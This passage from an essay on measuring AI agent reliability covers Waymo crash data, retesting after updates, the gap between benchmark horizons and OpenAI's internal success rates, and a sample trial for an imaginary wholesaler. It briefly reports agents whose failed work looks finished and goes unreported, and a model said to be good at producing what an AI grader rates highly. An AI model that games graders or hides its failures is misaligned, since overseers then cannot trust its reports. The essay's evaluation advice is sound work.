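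The results also depend on where the cars drive. The cars use only urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), and Waymo says its current cities get no appreciable snow. The comparison adjusts the human injury figures for unreported crashes, by an amount Waymo acknowledges is uncertain. An independent study of about 50 million earlier miles, covered in Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes overall but a higher rate than human drivers in Austin. Waymo's newer figures show 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in Austin. The two studies cover different years and kinds of crash, so they don't directly contradict each other.

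Companies that use AI agents could also learn how reliable the agents are from real work, though they would first have to find the failures. Injury crashes are hard to miss, and US rules require Waymo to report them. But if an agent enters a wrong figure in a spreadsheet, people may not notice it or count it as a failure.

### What to test again after an update

The result of a zero-failure test applies only to the version tested. When a company changes the model, its instructions or its tools, the count of passes starts again from zero, even if the change fixes a known fault. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse this could make the system. They think the only way to become confident in a fix is to run the new version for a long time without the fix causing a failure.

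The company can keep its checker and corrected answer keys, but it may need new tasks. If developers have studied the failed tasks while improving the agent, its later passes on those tasks are no longer a fair sample of its work. If the work changes, for example because of a new refund policy, the company also needs new tasks and a new test.

Comparing the old and new versions also takes many runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 2%, a tester needs about 2,300 tasks for each version, if the two versions do different tasks.

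A good record of past updates helps a little. If an observer starts with no opinion and has seen n successes in n attempts, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of another success at (n + 1) / (n + 2). After eight updates that all met the requirement, the chance that the ninth will meet it is 90%. The formula assumes the new update is similar to the earlier ones, which may not be true when a developer replaces the whole model.

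Waymo has a separate process for deciding whether each new software version is ready, and later uses its crash data to check that the process works. A company with less data may never finish testing one version before replacing it. At 50 requests a day, it takes 60 days to collect the 2,995 passes needed to show 99.9% reliability. If the company switches to a new model every month, it will see only about 1,500 requests from each model, enough to show 99.8% at best.

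## Whether benchmark reliability holds in real work

Even a test with 3,000 tasks supports a reliability claim only for the kind of work it sampled. Benchmark designers usually pick tasks that they can describe completely and mark automatically, and much paid work isn't like that. In 2026 OpenAI and Google published figures on how often agents finish jobs assigned by the companies' own staff. The rates are well below what benchmark horizons suggest.

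### What benchmark tasks leave out

METR's researchers acknowledged this problem from the start, and Witkin quotes their list of differences between METR's tasks and real ones. A program must be able to score every task, which leaves little room for open-ended work or value judgments. No task involves other autonomous agents, few require economizing on a limited resource, and few penalize a mistake. Lee describes real workplace tasks as often connected to other tasks and other people. It may be unclear what needs doing, the goal may change partway through, and people may disagree afterwards about whether the work was good.

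Suppose a manager asks an agent for last quarter's sales "the way the board likes them". A colleague would know that the board leaves out one-off orders. A benchmark version of the task would include that rule in the instructions, so an agent could pass it 20 times out of 20 and still give the manager the wrong total every time. But an agent in an office can ask what the board likes, which many benchmarks don't allow.

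Unclear requests already cause failures inside benchmarks. In the desktop tests by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, clearer instructions raised GPT-5's pass^3 by 12 points. Newer models can still have this trouble. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. This is his impression from using the model and reading other users' comments, and he did not measure it.

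Training may widen the gap between benchmarks and real work. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. According to Newsroom America, developers have more trouble using it on tasks where nobody can define success precisely or confirm it quickly, such as deciding what to research next. Most benchmark tasks are easy to check, so scores can rise faster than ability in other work. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models fell short on the open-ended tasks METR added in November 2026.

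### Grading the whole piece of work

Even in programming, work can pass automatic tests without being usable. In August 2025, METR tested this by giving 18 real tasks from large open-source projects to an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent's code passed the projects' own tests on 38% of the tasks. People then reviewed the passing code as a maintainer would, and none of it was ready to merge into the project. For example, it had too few tests of its own or didn't meet the project's standards for formatting and quality.

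The difference between 38% and zero matters less for a developer willing to repair the code. METR estimated that repairs to passing code would take 20 to 30 minutes on average, about a third of the time an experienced developer needed for the whole task. If a task takes 75 minutes by hand and a repair takes 25, a developer who repairs the agent's code when it passes and starts again when it fails would spend 56 minutes on average at a 38% pass rate. That excludes the time spent writing the request and reviewing the result, which could cancel out the saving. The sample is also small and the model is old.

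FrontierCode 2.0, a newer benchmark that the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, uses the stricter standard. An agent's change passes if the project's maintainer would merge it. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in Anthropic's comparison of models that November.

Measuring the effect of stricter grading requires grading the same work both ways, as METR did. Subtracting 49.1% from a score on another coding benchmark doesn't isolate that effect, because the tasks may also be harder. A human score would also make the 49.1% easier to interpret, since maintainers often send back a colleague's first version too. If they would merge 70% of first versions by people, an agent at 49.1% would succeed about 70% as often as those people.

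A maintainer who reads every change can reject the other half, but a company that relies only on its tests would merge any of those changes that pass.

### OpenAI's figures on its own research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a report from November 2026, estimates how often the company's agents finish research tasks on their own. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight.

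The rate depends heavily on the kind of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI with two that appear in a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026):

| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
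| Writing code for inference and serving (the systems that run finished models) | 25% |

Rates differ less between broader categories. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for August to October of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Some of the spread may come from task length instead of difficulty, if answering a question usually takes less time than writing serving code.

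An earlier report with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), explains how the company measured success in September. An AI agent classified researchers' sessions as successes or failures, using tasks whose outcomes it could determine. Task length was the estimated time a person would have needed. Ramez Naam compares these data with benchmark results in his essay *The Real World vs the Graphs* and notes that OpenAI updated its method for November.

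In its September method, OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome, which gives a reliable success rate only if there are few of them. If the classifier couldn't decide on a fifth of the tasks and 46% of the rest succeeded, the true success rate could be anywhere from 37% to 57%. OpenAI also recorded whether a person had stepped in. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one intervention, so counting every success would have given more than twice the rate that agents achieved alone.

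An AI classifier can also rate work too highly. OpenAI's researchers reported that agents often need close supervision because work that looks complete can contain mistakes that take a lot of effort to correct. Zvi adds that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. Checking the real outcome of each task reduces this risk, but some errors may not have surfaced by the time of the check.

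These success rates would be far too low for unattended work, yet the agents' users value them highly. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to working with a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026). By October the median researcher was using about $2,400 of agent work a day at list prices, and more than two thirds of researchers had run at least four agents at once. An agent that succeeds 46% of the time is very useful to an expert who can recognize and discard bad results.

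### Naam's comparison with benchmark horizons

Naam estimates that agents' success rate at OpenAI falls below 80% once tasks are longer than about 16 minutes. Google DeepMind published a similar chart with its model Gemini 4 Argon, though only for one period, and Naam puts the corresponding figure at about 9 minutes. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Naam raised the OpenAI one to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools.

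Naam extrapolates far longer 80% horizons for current models from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, using the five-point rule of thumb described earlier. The estimates are roughly nine hours, or 33 times the OpenAI figure, and six hours, or 41 times the Google figure. Naam argues that benchmarks favor clear-cut tasks because a program has to grade the results, and that real work is messier even in computer science. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania cites Naam's chart as a sign that graphs like METR's can mislead.

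OpenAI's two published success rates for October allow a rough check on the 16-minute figure. The rates are 46% for tasks of two to four hours and 35% for tasks in the next range. On METR's logarithmic scale, the midpoint of the first range is about 2 hours and 50 minutes, and the midpoint of the second is twice that. A logistic curve of the kind METR uses, drawn through these two points, has a slope of 0.66, a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 13 minutes, and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

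The match with Naam's figure is partly luck, since this curve includes no adjustment and extends far below the task lengths it was based on. With METR's shared slope of about 0.84, the same 46% would give an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Still, OpenAI's figures suggest an 80% horizon of tens of minutes, far short of nine hours.

### How much of the gap is real

Some requests are impossible, and no agent can succeed at them. In benchmarks, such tasks count as grading errors and designers try to remove them, but a researcher may well ask for a result that the data can't support. These requests do the most damage to the 80% horizon. If 10% of requests are impossible at every length, an observed success rate of 72% means that the agent succeeds at 80% of the possible ones. Redrawing the curve for different shares of impossible requests gives these 80% horizons:

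| Impossible requests | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 min | 16 min |
| 10% | 15 min | 26 min |
| 20% | 19 min | 44 min |

Impossible requests affect the estimated growth of the 80% horizon as well as its level. If there were none, the horizon rose by less than a third in seven months, but if a fifth of requests were impossible, it more than doubled. This weakens the argument from slow growth at 80%, unless the true share is small or Naam's adjustment already accounts for it correctly. But impossible requests alone can't explain the whole gap, because even if they made up half of the total, the 80% horizon in October would be about four and a half hours, half of the extrapolated figure.

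Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over, and that choice can raise or lower the measured success rate. Suppose an agent's success rate rises from 60% to 80% on easy tasks and from 10% to 30% on hard ones. If researchers respond by cutting the share of easy tasks from 80% to 40%, the overall rate stays at 50% despite the improvement. Conversely, an agent whose rates stayed at 60% and 10% would go from 23% to 46% overall if the share of easy tasks rose from 26% to 72%.

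OpenAI warns that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the rise. According to its September report, researchers were delegating more long and high-level work, which would lower the success rate. They were also using agents much more for technical help and for monitoring runs, which would raise it, because these two kinds of work had the highest success rates in November. Sorting tasks by length removes only part of this problem, because a three-hour monitoring job and a three-hour coding job are still in the same group.

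Errors in estimated task lengths shorten the measured 80% horizon in particular. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of 15-minute tasks and 40% of four-hour tasks. If a fifth of the tasks labeled as 15 minutes actually take four hours, the agent's measured success rate on tasks with that label drops from 90% to 80%. METR's own task lengths are subject to the same errors.

The largest correction concerns whose time the estimates describe. METR times people who are new to a project, and in one of its experiments they took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. If OpenAI's and Google's estimates describe a researcher working on familiar code, 16 minutes of that person's time could be more than an hour of a contractor's. Naam accepts that experts may be as much as ten times faster and argues that the gaps are much larger than that. Dividing them by the expert's advantage shows what is left:

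| Expert's speed compared with METR's contractors | Remaining gap at OpenAI | Remaining gap at Google |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 33 times | 41 times |
| 5 times as fast | 6.6 times | 8.2 times |
| 10 times as fast | 3.3 times | 4.1 times |
| 18 times as fast | 1.8 times | 2.3 times |

September's method, however, refers only to the time "a human" would take. If that means a skilled newcomer, the top row applies and Naam's gaps remain. Someone would have to time researchers and newcomers on the same sample of OpenAI's tasks to settle this.

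The benchmark figure of nine hours is also less certain than it looks, because nobody measured it. The longest 80% horizon METR has measured in Naam's chart is 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. That is 15 times the OpenAI figure, instead of 33. But that model is older than the ones OpenAI's researchers were using in October, so 15 probably understates the gap.

A gap of fixed size would matter less to forecasters than to buyers. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a later version of METR's original paper, argues that even if its measurements are off by a factor of 10, the trend still leads within a decade to agents that can do many software tasks that now take people days or weeks. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap is a delay of about a year and a half. Naam agrees that exponential growth quickly makes up such differences, so the argument depends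 heavily on how fast growth is inside the companies.

OpenAI's figures are less discouraging at 50% than at 80%. On the unadjusted curves, the 50% horizon rose from about 51 minutes in March to 2 hours and 13 minutes in October. It doubled every five months, which is slower than METR's latest figure but faster than the seven months in its original paper. Four rounded percentages are weak evidence for a growth rate, and the mix of tasks may have changed between those months.

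Naam is right that a benchmark horizon of several hours doesn't mean an agent will finish jobs of that length four times out of five in a real office. The 33-fold and 41-fold gaps are less certain, because experts' greater speed and impossible requests could together account for most of either gap, and the published data aren't enough to tell whether they do. The difference between 79% and 25% within one company is more useful than either horizon for someone deciding what to delegate.

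### How to run a trial on one's own work

A user can avoid most of these disputes by testing the agent on a sample of the work it would do. The sample should be drawn at random from records, for instance 40 requests from the last three months, because staff asked to nominate examples will tend to remember tidy ones. Each request should keep its original wording and attachments, however vague. The agent should work on a copy of the company's files so that a bad run does no harm.

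Testers should keep impossible requests in the sample, because the agent will receive them in real use. The correct response to such a request may be a question or an explanation of what is missing, and the tester should record that as the task's pass criterion.

The criteria have to be fixed before anyone sees the agent's work. "The account manager would send this without changing it, and every amount matches the ledger" leaves much less room for argument than "good quality." Including some work by staff, without telling reviewers which is which, shows how strict the reviewers are and gives the agent a fair standard to meet. A second reviewer should grade part of the sample, since frequent disagreement means the criterion needs rewriting.

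The agent should then do every task several times from the same starting point. Three runs per task are enough to show whether successes repeat, but extra runs don't replace the need for more tasks.

During each run, someone should log every intervention, how many minutes it took, and whether the agent reported each failure. Answering a sensible question from the agent also counts as help, but the log should list it separately, because a new colleague would ask too. The minutes have to be timed with a clock, not estimated afterward. In a discussion at a 2025 conference, summarized by AI Engineer, one participant argued that people's memory of how long a task took is particularly unreliable.

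Here is how the results might look for an imaginary wholesaler that drew 40 requests at random and ran each three times:

| Kind of task | Tasks | Runs passed without help | Runs passed with help | Runs failed (silently) | Tasks passed without help in all 3 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order-status questions | 20 | 57 of 60 | 1 | 2 (1) | 18 |
| Invoice corrections | 12 | 24 of 36 | 6 | 6 (4) | 6 |
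| Replies to complaints | 8 | 9 of 24 | 9 | 6 (5) | 1 |

The agent passes 75% of runs without help, or 88% if passes with help count. Neither overall rate describes its performance on any of the three kinds of work. Without help, it passes 95% of runs on order-status questions, 67% on invoices and 38% on complaints.

The wholesaler can then use the logged minutes to see what each kind of task costs in staff time. Suppose a person reviews every run, helps where needed, and redoes the task by hand if the run still fails. The average number of minutes per task is then:

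| Kind of task | Entirely by hand | Reviewing | Helping | Redoing | Total with the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order-status questions | 6 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| Invoice corrections | 20 | 6.0 | 1.0 | 3.3 | 10.3 |
| Replies to complaints | 15 | 8.0 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 14.8 |

With help, the agent passes three quarters of its runs on complaints, but it saves almost no time because reading a draft and guiding the agent take nearly as long as writing the reply. It halves the time for invoice corrections, though someone has to check them, since four of the six failures looked like finished work.

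Order-status questions are the only candidates for unattended use, and the trial is too small to justify approving them. On two of the 20 tasks, at least one run failed or needed help, and even a perfect record on 20 tasks wouldn't show 90% reliability with 95% confidence. The wholesaler could keep reviewing the answers for a few more weeks, at about a minute each, and count new requests until it has enough. It could also check whether the two requests have something in common, such as an order split between two deliveries, and send requests of that kind to a person.

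If the wholesaler had deliberately included extra complaints to learn more about them, the overall 75% would be misleading. The wholesaler would have to weight the pass rate for each kind of request by that kind's share of real requests. If complaints made up 5% of real requests, order-status questions 65% and invoices 30%, the overall pass rate would be 84%.

Once the agent is in daily use, the company should also log which requests staff keep for themselves. Otherwise it could have trouble interpreting its own figures, as OpenAI did, because a rising success rate may only mean that staff have stopped giving the agent difficult work.
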